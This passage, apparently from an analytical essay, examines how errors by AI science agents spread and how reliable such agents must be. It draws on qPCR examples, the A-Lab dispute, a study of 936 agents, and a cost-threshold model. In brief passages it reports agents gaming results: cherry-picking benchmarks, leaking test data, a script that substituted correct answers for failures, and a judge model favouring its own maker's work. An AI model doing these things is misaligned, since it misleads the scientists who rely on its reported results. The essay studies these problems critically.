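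Models may also be biased towards their own work. A 2024 study by Panickssery and colleagues, cited by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, found that language models acting as judges can recognise their own output and prefer it. Claude Opus 5.5 may have shown a similar bias when regrading the 30 papers. It was more lenient than GPT-6 Astra towards every agent, and most of all towards those from its own maker, Anthropic, though the differences between makers could be chance. A model with this bias may be slow to see what is wrong with its own analysis, although preferring one's own writing is not quite the same as accepting a failed experiment.

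Repeating the protocol and comparing the answers is a better check, provided that the mistakes differ from run to run. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), researchers in London had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeat a published analysis of 7,802 eyes treated for macular degeneration. They ran each of three versions of the software three times. When Claude had to write its own analysis plan, all six runs of two versions selected 5,794 eyes for one analysis, instead of the 5,978 in the published study. In each of these runs, Claude had used a strict inequality at a cutoff, which wrongly excluded 184 eyes. Comparing these six runs would not have revealed the mistake.

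In another run, Claude split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows of data instead of 35,949 and made the statistical model look better than it was. The model's concordance, a measure of how well it predicts which patients reach an outcome first, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. The researchers noticed because they could compare this with the published value, and they write that nobody could have detected the error from the output alone.

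Separate software, too, can miss the same errors as an agent, as chemists argued had happened at the A-Lab, the overnight materials laboratory in Berkeley. In 2023, its team reported that the lab had made 41 of 58 target compounds (71 percent). The targets came from computer predictions, and software identified what the robots had made from the way each powder scattered X-rays.

In 2024, Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and their colleagues re-examined the A-Lab's reported products and concluded in *PRX Energy* that it had not discovered any new materials. They judged the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns unreliable. They also pointed out that the predictions gave each element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real materials different elements often share positions. They argued that about two thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds with shared positions.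 Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied that a person could analyse the patterns better, but that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. If the critics are right, the A-Lab made many real compounds but was wrong each time it reported a new one.

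## How wrong results contaminate later work

A wrong fold change does little harm until a biologist or an agent uses it to choose the next gene to study, adds it to a shared dataset or trains a model on it. Contamination is the spread of a wrong result into the data, models and decisions that use it.

The word contamination has two other common meanings. At the bench, it means foreign material in a sample, such as the carry-over between wells that AEGIS checks for in a robot's code. In AI research, it usually means that test questions or answers have leaked into a model's training data, so the model's score overstates its ability. Both can lead to wrong results contaminating later work. Carry-over affects only one plate until someone enters the shrunken fold change in a database, and a laboratory may trust an agent it should be supervising because of an inflated test score.

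### Errors that an agent builds on

A wrong result most directly contaminates the agent's own later work, because each step takes its input from earlier ones. In September 2026, the trade publication PharmaVoice reported that a chemistry agent made a small error while checking whether a molecule had a known side effect on the liver or bile ducts, then kept going (Mukherjee, 2026, *An AI agent made a tiny drug R&D mistake*). Mukherjee asks what happens when a wrong answer becomes the basis for the next decision.

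*Masked Diffusion Language Agents for Tool-Integrated Chemical Reasoning* (2026) follows a similar error step by step. An agent had to predict the product of a chemical reaction and then find the product's properties. It got the product's structure wrong, and some of its tools returned inconsistent answers. The agent sent similar queries again instead of going back to the structure, and its final answer still relied on the error. Another agent, built on the kind of model the paper advocates, checked and corrected the structure before it looked anything up.

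The data describing a molecule can also change as an agent passes it from one program to another. The survey *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) lists missing hydrogen atoms, wrong units and lost information about the molecule's three-dimensional arrangement as common faults.

In drug discovery, an early mistake can invalidate whole stages of work. *Mozi* (2026) gives the example of an agent that picks a protein variant unrelated to the disease. The search for molecules that bind to it may then run for hours on expensive processors without errors, but the results will be worthless. Mozi, the system in the paper, therefore divides the work into stages and tests the output of each before the next begins.

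Loose cut-offs also pass errors to later steps. In one task from *TxBench-PP* (2026), a test of agents on preclinical drug data, models carried forward all 33 kinases (a family of enzymes) that showed any binding, although the data supported only eight. A laboratory that studied all 33 equally would spend about three quarters of its effort on the 25 kinases the data didn't support.

Warnings are lost more easily than numbers as results pass from one step to the next. *DISCERN* (2026), which tested eight models on scientific work, found that an agent could recognise a limitation in its evidence and still leave it out of its conclusions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) points out that logs rarely show whether a different tool would have given a sounder result, so someone reading the final report may be unable to tell whether a discovery was made with the right tool.

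*Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) measures this kind of spread by scoring an agent's tool calls twice, once with a correct record of the earlier calls and once with the agent's own record, including its mistakes. The difference between the scores shows how much the earlier mistakes hurt later calls, apart from any decline caused by a longer record.

### When a laboratory learns from its own errors

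In a self-driving laboratory, a model predicts which experiment is worth doing next, robots run it, and the result updates the model. A wrong result therefore changes which experiments come next. The model has little else to correct it, because feedback from biological experiments is sparse, delayed and noisy (Zitnik, 2026, *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*).

How long the damage lasts depends on the direction of the error. Suppose an agent is screening compounds for one that raises a gene's activity. After a falsely high reading, the agent runs more experiments on that compound and similar ones. These use up a few plates but reveal the error when they fail to show the effect. A falsely low reading, perhaps from a reused tip, makes the agent drop the compound. Nothing prompts the agent to test it again, so the error can last indefinitely.

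An error that affects every reading in the same way may not mislead the laboratory. With the over-diluted standards from the qPCR example, every eightfold change comes out as 6.9-fold, but the compounds' ranking doesn't change, so the agent still picks the best one. The error causes trouble when another group combines the 6.9 with its own correct measurements.

### Incomplete virus datasets

Virologists build many of their datasets from NCBI Virus, a public database of viral sequences, often by setting a long list of filters by hand on its website. *Paving the way for agents in biology* (Luebbert, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, reports a test of AI agents on this task. Luebbert's team wrote 120 realistic requests covering 40 pathogens and worked out by hand how many records each should return. The six systems tested, including versions of Claude and GPT and two specialised scientific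 agents, averaged between 16.9 and 91.3 percent accuracy.

Luebbert says this work needs effectively 100 percent accuracy, because a single missing record can change whether a diagnostic test appears to cover the strains in circulation. One request was for Ebola sequences collected from people in Africa between January and June 2014. The correct number was 266, but Claude Sonnet 4, an older model, returned 106 in its first run, 15 in its second and 5 in its third.

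The team then used each dataset to estimate when the viruses last had a common ancestor, which indicates when the outbreak began. The hand-made dataset gave January 2014, in line with earlier research. One of the agent's two small datasets gave 1922, which is obviously wrong. The agent's dataset of 106, the most complete of its three, gave April 2014. It was missing the sequences from Guinea, where the epidemic started. This dataset was the most likely of the three to mislead someone, because its date looks reasonable but is three months late.

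Some agents returned too few records because they stopped partway through large sets, and others returned too many because they applied the filters wrongly. Accuracy fell as requests became more complex, especially with more than three or four filters. Luebbert blames the database more than the models, because much of its filtering works only through the website and an agent has to reconstruct it from several services.

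Her team's remedy was gget virus, a program that carries out a request the same way every time and logs how it got the result. With it, every agent scored above 90 percent, GPT-5.5 reached 99.7 percent, and most of the variation between runs disappeared. In one of the 360 runs where it wasn't given the tool, GPT-5.5 found and used gget virus on its own, and that was the only one of those runs in which it got that request right.

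Luebbert's team built both the test and the tool, so a trial by another group would be useful. A bug in a shared program would give every agent the same wrong dataset, but fixing it once would correct every later retrieval, which isn't possible for mistakes that an agent makes afresh in each run.

### The cost of finding an error late

A study that combines many results depends on each of them being right. If 2 percent of accepted results are wrong and the errors are independent, a study that relies on ten of them has an 18 percent chance of including at least one wrong result. If 33 percent are wrong, the chance is 98 percent.

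Those studies then feed others. Suppose that each result goes into $u$ new results the following month, each of those goes into $u$ more the month after, and checks stop a share $c$ of the errors on the way. Each wrong result then causes an average of $R = u(1-c)$ further ones per round, and after $d$ months the expected number of wrong results is

$$1 + R + R^2 + \cdots + R^d$$

With two uses per result:

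| Months before discovery | No errors stopped | Half stopped | Three quarters stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 127 | 7 | 2.0 |
| 12 | 8,191 | 13 | 2.0 |

If each result takes five hours to redo, as the qPCR measurement does, and no checks stop the error, correcting it takes 75 hours after three months and 635 hours after six. After a year it takes about 41,000 hours, or 20 years of one person's full-time work. These totals don't include any harm from decisions people have already based on the wrong results.

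When $R$ is below 1, the spread dies out, and the total number of wrong results averages at most $1/(1-R)$. To keep $R$ below 1, checks have to stop more than half of the errors if each result is used twice, and more than 90 percent if each is used ten times. A widely used dataset therefore needs much stricter checks than a result that nobody else will use.

Real science is less regular than this. Many results are never used again, a few are used thousands of times, and a study can cite a number without depending on it. But speed still matters because the total depends on the number of rounds. An agent that finished a round every night would reach 127 wrong results in six days instead of six months.

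Finding an error early limits the damage. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model on 372 mathematical problems. *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them within 24 hours because of errors. *Math Papers Retracted by OpenAI After Sign Error* (Voss, 2026) reports that a single wrong sign had carried through two dependent proofs. Mathematicians can trace such an error because a proof cites the earlier results it uses. Biologists often have no comparable record, though Zitnik proposes that AI systems keep one, linking each experimental result to the hypothesis behind it.

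Misidentified cell lines are an example of an error corrected very late. A cell line is a population of cells that laboratories grow and pass on to one another for years. Fast-growing cells, most famously the HeLa cells taken from a cervical cancer in 1951, have repeatedly got into cultures of other cells and replaced them. Researchers who thought they were studying liver or larynx cells were studying cervical cancer cells. The geneticist Stanley Gartler warned about this in the 1960s.

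Half a century later, Serge Horbach and Willem Halffman found 32,755 papers that reported research on misidentified cells, and estimated that half a million other papers cited them (*The ghosts of HeLa*, 2017). The problem was not shrinking. Some of the conclusions probably still hold, for instance where any human cell would have worked, but someone has to read each paper to find out. At ten minutes per paper, reading all 32,755 would take one person working full time almost three years.

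### When checkers share blind spots

Science limits the spread of errors partly because other people repeat the work and criticise it. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, argues that AI agents built on the same model cannot do this for one another. Human checkers catch mistakes because they are largely independent of the people they check, with different equipment, training and incentives. In a fully automated laboratory, agents with the same training data might propose the hypothesis, design the experiment, analyse the data and validate the result. Every later check, including replication by such agents, would then share any bias introduced at the start.

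He adds that the next generation of models will train on the results, so a flawed result becomes an assumption behind new hypotheses. The error is then harder to correct, because withdrawing a paper does not change a model that has already learned from it.

The essay contains no measurements, but a simple calculation shows how much shared blind spots could matter. In this example, an agent succeeds half the time, and each checker misses 20 percent of failed runs but never rejects a good one. The laboratory accepts a result only if every checker does. In the right-hand column, half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot they all share, so that blind spot alone lets 10 percent of failures past every checker.

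| Number of checkers | Accepted results that are wrong, unrelated misses | Accepted results that are wrong, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 17% |
| 2 | 3.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9.1% |

When checkers share a blind spot, adding a second checker helps somewhat, but adding three more hardly helps. Using models from different companies should shrink the blind spot. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) introduces MoltJournal, an experimental journal for AI agents. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that the journal chooses each panel of reviewers from different model families where possible. But models from different companies have learned from much of the same text, so they are unlikely to be fully independent.

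### The experiment with 936 AI scientists

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, November 2026) provides evidence both for and against Jeannot's argument. In the study, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on small language models, and reviewed one another's work. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models, so many of them were checking work by closely related models.

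Agents that only read each other's papers were bad at telling broken work from corrected work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal whose referees saw only the text of each draft, at a cost of less than four cents per review. The referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the limitation. If every objection had meant rejection, the journal would have accepted five broken drafts and six corrected ones. About 45 percent of its accepted papers would have been broken, compared with 50 percent of those submitted.

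Agents did much better when they worked with the code. While the journal's referees could not run for lack of credit, its editor, also an agent, read the code of three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found that the code in each did not match the paper's claims. One script, for example, replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found leaked benchmark answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leaked answers, the paper's accuracy figure fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

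Running code also separated good criticisms from bad ones. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' objections into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. The paper's main conclusion was overturned by 77 of the 156 objections that referees had called major and by 24 of the 120 minor ones.

Twenty of the 62 agents in the first laboratory also announced mistakes in their own claims before publishing their studies. They made 32 corrections, often within hours. That is fast enough to prevent most of the growth shown in the table of delays above, although nobody knows how many errors went uncorrected.

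Jeannot's argument therefore holds up well for agents that judge one another's prose, but less well for agents that can run something. A script gives the same output whichever model wrote the paper, so running it can reveal an agent's mistake even when every other agent shares it. Jeannot names contact with nature as the ultimate check in science. That contact was easy for these agents because their experiments were computations with saved files. In the qPCR protocol, the equivalent check would require a fresh extraction, and the first run may have used up the cells.

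The agents misread their results even when their code worked. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68 percent presented this as proof that no effect existed. Researchers who believe such a claim have no reason to test for the effect again, so the error can last as long as a falsely low reading in a self-driving laboratory. In another case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their access to a model and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

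Agent papers scored higher for experimental rigour than 202 matched human preprints, but this is weak evidence that they were more rigorous. The raters were two Gemini models that saw only the text, and all 21 text-only judging set-ups the researchers examined failed a simple test involving scrambled text. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

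The experiment is a weak test of how far wrong results spread, because the agents rarely built long sequences of work on one another's findings. Their citation chains were no deeper than chance would produce.

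## Is 50 percent enough? The argument and the objections

The argument against letting an agent work alone when half of its runs fail has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful scientific work chains many steps and protocols together.
2. A substantial share of an agent's failures go unnoticed.
3. An accepted wrong result costs more than no result.
4. So unsupervised delegation at 50 percent does more harm than good.

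Strictly, the conclusion also requires that the wrong results do more harm than the right ones do good, which depends on what the laboratory uses them for.

### How well the premises hold

Analyses in published studies do build on one another. In Koch's benchmark, 82 of the 138 outputs depended on at least one earlier analysis. But a 50 percent success rate for a whole protocol already accounts for every step, so a long protocol is no less reliable than a short one with the same rate. Chaining counts against the agent only when one protocol depends on the result of another. The first premise therefore does not apply to a measurement that answers a question by itself and that nobody builds on.

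Later stages are not always harder, either. Koch's agents did best on the second-stage outputs, reproducing 44 percent of them.

*DeltaScience* (2026), a benchmark of 65 research tasks in fields from fusion physics to medicinal chemistry, strongly supports the second premise. All the work happens on a computer, and a separate program tests each result against scientific criteria. Eleven combinations of model and harness tried every task five times. Of the runs that scored zero, 68.4 percent had finished normally and delivered a result that failed the test. Another 28.2 percent ran out of time, and 3.4 percent ended in a refusal or a software error.

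The best system, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the company's Codex harness, passed in 55.7 percent of its runs and timed out or broke down in 4.9 percent. The remaining 39.4 percent produced a finished result that failed. If a laboratory had discarded only the runs that timed out or broke down, 41 percent of the results it kept would have been failures. Some of these were probably weak designs rather than false findings, since 23 of the tasks require a design, such as a molecule or a magnetic coil.

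Such failures are also easy to overlook in a finished paper. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which Luo and colleagues examined two AI systems that carry out research and write it up. The systems picked favourable benchmarks, let test data leak into training, misused metrics and selected results after seeing them.

The third premise, that a wrong result is worse than no result, is true of most results that people act on. Researchers who get a wrong result stop working on a question they would otherwise know was still open. The premise fails when somebody will test the result before using it, because the only harm from a wrong result is then one extra test.

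### Trying again until a run passes

An agent that fails can try again. If each run has an independent 50 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of seven succeeds is $1 - 0.5^7$, or 99.2 percent. If the laboratory could check each run perfectly and stop at the first success, it would need two runs on average.

Now suppose the check accepts every correct result and half of the wrong ones. Each try has a 50 percent chance of producing an accepted correct result, a 25 percent chance of producing an accepted wrong one, and a 25 percent chance of rejection. After a rejection, the agent starts again with the same odds. On average, the laboratory accepts one wrong result for every two correct ones, no matter how many times the agent retries.

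Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the general formula. Let $p$ be the success rate, $s$ the miss rate and $A = p + (1-p)s$ the chance that the check accepts a given run. The chance of ending up with a correct result within $n$ tries is

$$\frac{p}{A}\left(1 - (1-A)^n\right)$$

As $n$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 and the whole expression approaches $p/A$, the share of accepted results that are correct. For an agent that succeeds half the time:

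| Tries allowed | Perfect check | Check misses 2% of failures | Check misses 50% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 74.5% | 62.5% |
| 7 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 66.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 98.0% | 66.7% |
| *Accepted results that are wrong, for any number of tries* | 0% | 2.0% | 33% |

More tries make it more likely that the laboratory gets a result, but they do nothing for the accepted-error rate.

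Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan showed this with computer programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They let models write programs until one passed a standard set of tests, then ran a much more thorough set on the program that passed. The programs that passed the standard tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models, so in many cases a weak model with unlimited tries could not match a single try by a strong one. When the researchers counted each correct program as a gain of 1 and each accepted wrong one as a loss of up to 8, the best number of tries was often five or fewer, even if computing was free, and for some weak models it was zero.

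The calculation so far assumes that the agent has the same chance of success on every protocol, which is far from true. If GPT-6.2 Astra had a 55.7 percent chance on every *DeltaScience* task, it would pass 98 percent of them at least once in five tries. It actually passed 60 percent. It succeeded all five times on 32 tasks, never on 26, and had mixed results on only seven, where retrying could help.

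Other agents are less consistent and have more to gain. In *ScienceIDE* (2026), a set of tasks built from scientific software, 28 percent of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three tries. Google's Gemini had mixed results on 33 of 85 tasks and OpenAI's Astra on eight.

Retrying can also increase the share of accepted results that are wrong. For example, an agent might always succeed at a third of its protocols, never succeed at another third, and succeed half the time at the rest, with a check that misses 2 percent of failed runs, independently on each run. If the agent runs each protocol once, 2 percent of the accepted results are wrong. If it retries until a result passes, up to seven tries in total, 7 percent are wrong. With no limit on tries, 34 percent are wrong, because every protocol the agent cannot do eventually produces a wrong result that passes. The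 increase is smaller if the agent repeats the same mistake and the check treats it the same way each time, but then retrying doesn't help either.

A laboratory that wants another attempt at a task might do better to switch agents than to rerun the same one. The 11 systems together passed 47 of the 65 tasks at least once, compared with 39 for GPT-6.2 Astra alone. Each attempt at the bench also needs a fresh sample, so seven tries at the qPCR measurement would use seven batches of cells.

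### When checking is cheap

Retrying works well in mathematics because proofs can be checked almost perfectly. A mathematician states a theorem in the programming language Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step of a proposed proof. *Eureka* (2026) describes a public service in which an AI model writes such proofs on request. Before returning a proof, the service rebuilds the original statement separately, confirms that the model has not altered it, rejects any proof with gaps or unapproved assumptions, and runs the proof through the kernel again. On a benchmark of problems from the Putnam competition for university students, the model's work cost 17 cents per problem, including failed attempts.

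Under these conditions even a success rate far below 50 percent is acceptable. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) set AI systems to work on 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per attempt. At a success rate of 3 percent, each solution costs about $10,000. The other 97 attempts in every hundred waste money, but they do not add false theorems to mathematics. (Lean cannot tell whether the formal statement captures the question that the mathematician meant to ask, so somebody still has to read the statement.)

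Suppose that checking one run takes a share $v$ of the time a person would need to do the work by hand. An agent with success rate $p$ needs $1/p$ runs on average for each success, so checking takes $v/p$ of that time. Delegation saves the person time only if $v$ is less than $p$. Checking a run must therefore take less than half as long as doing the work if the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time, and less than 3 percent as long if it succeeds 3 percent of the time, which is easy when the kernel does the checking.

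For the five-hour qPCR measurement, a biologist might spend an hour checking the controls, the efficiency and the log. Checking two runs would then take two hours, saving her three, but she could still miss an unstable reference gene. The only full check is to repeat the measurement with fresh cells and a sound method, and then she has her own answer and no longer needs the agent's.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, calls this the validation bottleneck. Agents have made ideas and candidate solutions easy to produce, but testing them at the bench is still slow and expensive. When the company's AlphaEvolve agent searches for a new catalyst, for example, somebody still has to make and measure its top-scoring candidates. Automated laboratories help in some fields, but they don't make cells grow faster.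 Zitnik adds that a biomedical test is often only partially informative, so even a candidate that passes may be wrong.

The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative shows what full checks can cost. It asked laboratories across Brazil to repeat published experiments, a third of which used reverse transcription PCR, the family of methods that includes the 40-step example. According to eLife's *Reproducibility*, an interview with the coordinators, the project had a budget of about $208,000 and produced 97 valid replications, or roughly $2,100 for each one.

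Autonomous discovery has so far succeeded mostly where results are easy to check. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* found nine systems that complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to tested result. Seven rely on a mechanical check or running code. Physical experiments have independently validated only one of the nine, a 2020 system for optimising materials that predates agents built on language models.

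Many computer analyses can be checked quickly but not completely, which puts them between a proof and an assay. One *DeltaScience* task is to reconstruct the edge of the plasma in a fusion experiment at 212 moments. A run passes if its error is below 33.83 millimetres at 95 percent of those moments. One passing run was within 33.08 millimetres at 95 percent of the moments but was off by 62.53 millimetres at the worst one. An error that large would matter to someone studying that moment, though perhaps not to someone studying the whole discharge.

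### People fail too

The alternative to an agent is usually a person, and people also get protocols wrong. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) gave three biology tasks to people with a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience. They had up to five hours for each task and could not use AI. Their average scores were 33, 22 and 20 percent. Excluding runs in which a model refused to take part, every agent tested beat the median expert on all three tasks.

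An agent at 50 percent would compare well with those experts, but there were only 9 to 13 of them per task, and they were recruited for the test and worked under time pressure. A biologist who runs the same protocol every week should do much better.

The Brazilian initiative tested working laboratories on methods they had volunteered to use. Between 15 and 45 percent of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria was applied. The strictest criterion required at least half of an experiment's replications to show a statistically significant effect on their own. The most lenient required the original effect to fall within the range that the replications predicted.

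These figures measure how often results replicated, not how often people carried out a protocol correctly. A laboratory can follow a protocol perfectly and fail to replicate a result because the original was a fluke, because the effect is too small to detect with so few animals, or because its cells respond differently. A badly run experiment can also match the original by luck. The published methods also had gaps that each laboratory filled in its own way, so three laboratories repeating one experiment followed three slightly different protocols.

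The coordinators tried to separate the two kinds of failure. The laboratories did not know the original results, and a committee used a report on each experiment to judge whether the work was valid, without seeing the outcome. Of the 143 completed replications, 46 (32 percent) did not count as valid. This is closer to a human failure rate for whole protocols, though probably too high, since poor documentation could also disqualify a replication. The coordinators told eLife that laboratories broke their own protocols "quite frequently".

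The standard for an agent cannot be perfection. But an agent and a person with the same success rate may not be equally safe. It depends on how easily someone notices their mistakes, and on whether many agents or many people make the same mistake at once.

Human errors are probably easier to notice while the work is going on. A person at the bench can see that the layers in the tube look cloudy, and she may remember that she lost count of the wells. Wang and colleagues found that agents often carry on despite having evidence of an error. But an agent can leave a complete log, so its errors may be easier to trace afterwards if somebody reads it. To get a comparable record from people, the initiative had to design detailed spreadsheets, and even then many problems came to light only when outsiders reviewed the record.

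The evidence that human errors are less correlated is indirect but fairly good. The initiative's results varied a great deal between laboratories, even though nobody had a reason to favour any outcome. That variation makes replication harder, but it also makes errors easier to notice, because laboratories that go wrong in different ways will disagree. Copies of one agent can agree on the same wrong answer, as happened when six runs left out the same 184 eyes. Different agents also tend to struggle with the same work. Across the *DeltaScience* tasks, the average correlation between two systems' scores was 0.60, and all 11 systems scored zero on the same six tasks. But people also find the same problems hard, so shared difficulty does not prove that the agents made the same mistakes.

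A flaw in a popular model can also affect every laboratory that uses it, while a postdoc with a bad pipetting habit spoils her own experiments. And laboratories don't let people who fail this often work alone. If a new student got half of her runs wrong, somebody would check her work until she improved.

### Exploration and confirmation

Early research can tolerate many errors. *Distinguishing between Exploratory and Confirmatory Preclinical Research Will Improve Translation* (Kimmelman, Mogil and Dirnagl, 2014) divides drug development research into exploratory work, which picks promising treatments out of a vast field, and confirmatory work, which produces rigorous evidence about a few of them. *Resolving the Tension Between Exploration and Confirmation in Preclinical Biomedical Research* argues that research at the edge of knowledge is bound to produce many false positives, so the pivotal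 results need a separate investigation.

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 compounds, ten of which raise a gene's activity, and an agent measures each one once. Half of its runs succeed and give the right answer. A failed run shows a rise one time in ten, whatever the compound does. On average, the agent will report 55 hits, five or six of them real. Most of the hits are false, but about one in ten is real, compared with one in a hundred of the original compounds. A biologist can also measure 55 compounds carefully, which she could never do with all 1,000.

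But the laboratory also loses four or five of the ten good compounds, and it can't tell from the results which ones. That loss is acceptable if the laboratory needs only one good compound, but not if the screen is meant to find every compound with a dangerous side effect.

Confirmation also has to come from something more reliable than the first screen. If the same agent remeasures the 55 hits and keeps those that show a rise again, five or six will remain, and 45 percent of them will be false. That calculation assumes the errors in the two runs are unrelated. But a compound that suppresses the reference gene will look like a hit every time an agent relies on that gene, so a second run would appear to confirm it.

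Google DeepMind's essay includes a small example in which the division of labour worked. Gary Peltz, a researcher at Stanford, was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and the company's Co-Scientist agent suggested three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of his drugs helped. Two of the agent's three blocked the scarring, and its wrong suggestion added one extra test.

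The Brazilian coordinators think it is probably fine for most laboratories to keep exploring, as long as somebody can confirm the important findings. They also found that few academic laboratories are used to confirmatory work. If agents produce many more exploratory results and the capacity to confirm them does not grow, more of those results will enter datasets and papers unconfirmed. Errors are no longer tolerable at that point, because the next user may not know that a number came from a first screen.

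### When 50 percent is enough

An agent that succeeds half the time can still be acceptable despite these objections, but only if a reliable safeguard catches its failures before anyone uses the results. A finished result needs a check that does not depend on the agent's own judgment and misses very few failures, perhaps one in a hundred. The check also has to cost less than half as much as doing the work, or there is little point in delegating.

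Failed runs must also be safe and waste little of value, so a protocol that uses up a patient's only biopsy is a poor candidate however good the check is. The laboratory should limit the number of tries, because an agent that can retry forever will eventually get a wrong result past almost any check.

A laboratory can check an exploratory result later if it keeps the result apart from its confirmed data, confirms it by a more reliable method before anyone relies on it, and can tolerate losing the good candidates that the agent misses.

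| Task for an agent that succeeds half the time | Check before anyone uses the result | Is 50 percent enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Prove a stated theorem in Lean | The kernel checks every step | Yes |
| Screen 1,000 compounds for a few leads | A biologist measures every hit carefully | Yes, if missing about half of the good compounds is acceptable |
| Write a program for a pipetting robot | A simulator and a rule checker test it before it touches a sample | Only if a trial run also catches errors that no rule covers |
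| Measure a fold change for a paper or a shared dataset | The controls on the plate | No |

The controls can all look normal even when the reference gene or the dilutions are wrong, so normal controls don't show that the fold change is correct. A biologist could catch both errors by adding a second reference gene and independently prepared standards, but she would still need to know how many other failures the improved check misses.

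## Setting a threshold from the harm an error would do

The reliability an agent needs depends on how much harm its failures would do. A wrong fold change that leads to one unnecessary experiment does little harm, but the same error could be disastrous if a company used the number to choose a drug's dose. One way to set a threshold is to assign a numerical value to each outcome.

### Weighing gains against losses

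Let $V$ be what a correct result is worth to the laboratory, and $C$ the cost of running the protocol once and checking the result. A failure that the check catches costs a further $L_1$ in lost time and samples. A silent failure costs $L_2$, which includes any later work that relies on the wrong result. If the check misses a share $s$ of failures, the average failure costs

$$K = (1-s)L_1 + sL_2$$

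An agent with success rate $p$ gains $pV$ per run on average and loses $C + (1-p)K$. Delegating the measurement is better than not making it at all when the gain exceeds the loss, which happens when

$$p > \frac{C+K}{V+K}$$

Suppose a correct fold change is worth $1,000, running and checking the protocol costs $100, a caught failure costs $200, and a missed failure costs $20,000 because the laboratory goes on to study the wrong gene. If the check misses 10 percent of failures, the average failure costs $2,180 and the threshold is 72 percent. If the check misses 1 percent, the average failure costs $398 and the threshold drops to 36 percent. An agent that succeeds half the time would lose the laboratory $690 per run with the first check and earn it $201 with the second. The agent would break even with a check that misses 3 percent.

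These figures are for a check that accepts every good result. If the check wrongly rejected 10 percent of good results, the first threshold would rise to 75 percent.

The same rule gives very different thresholds as the cost of a silent failure changes:

| Cost of a silent failure | No check | Check misses 10% | Check misses 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 70% | 35% | 26% |
| $20,000 | 96% | 72% | 36% |
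| $200,000 | 99.6% | 96% | 72% |
| $2,000,000 | 99.96% | 99.6% | 96% |

When silent failures account for most of the cost, making the check ten times better offsets a tenfold increase in harm. But even a perfect check would leave the threshold at 25 percent, because caught failures still waste money.

### If a biologist could do the work instead

Comparing the agent with doing nothing makes sense only if nobody has time to make the measurement. If a biologist would otherwise make it, the agent has to be a better choice than she is. Say that she succeeds at a rate $p_h$ and costs $C_h$ per run, and that her failures cost as much on average as the agent's. The agent is then the better choice when

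$$p > p_h - \frac{C_h - C}{V+K}$$

The agent can be somewhat less reliable than the biologist because it is cheaper. If she succeeds 90 percent of the time at a cost of $400, the agent must succeed 81 percent of the time with the check that misses 10 percent of failures, or 69 percent with the one that misses 1 percent. The allowable gap shrinks as errors become more expensive. If a silent failure costs $200,000, the agent's success rate with the weaker check can be at most 1.4 percentage points below hers.

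Her mistakes may also be easier to notice than the agent's. If the check missed 5 percent of her failures and 10 percent of the agent's, the agent would need a success rate of 84 percent instead of 81.

### When nobody knows the cost

The cost of a silent failure is the hardest number to estimate because it depends on how far the wrong result spreads, and the laboratory can't know in advance how soon someone will discover the error. In the earlier example where each result feeds two more every month and nothing stops the errors, redoing the affected work takes 75 hours if someone discovers the error after three months and 635 hours if it takes six. At $80 an hour, that is $6,000 or $50,800. With a check that misses 10 percent of failures, the threshold is 49 percent at three months and 86 percent at six.

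This uncertainty matters less with a better check. If the check misses 1 percent, the two thresholds are 28 and 47 percent, so an agent at 50 percent is worth using in either case.

People outside the laboratory may bear most of the loss. If a wrong result costs the laboratory $20,000 and the groups that rely on its data another $180,000, a laboratory that counts only its own loss will set the threshold at 72 percent instead of 96. Including everyone's losses corrects the calculation, but the people who would be harmed still haven't agreed to the risk.

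The rule also fails for catastrophes. It averages over many runs, which is reasonable when the benefits of good runs can offset the harm from bad ones, but no number of correct fold changes makes up for a fatal explosion. Engineers usually limit how often such an event may happen, whatever the benefits. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation certification classifies failures as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. A laboratory could likewise let an agent fail harmlessly in half its runs but require that it almost never do anything dangerous.

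### Starting from a tolerable error rate

A laboratory that can't price its errors can decide what share of accepted results may be wrong. Call this tolerance $a$. Rearranging the formula for the accepted-error rate gives the highest miss rate that the check may have:

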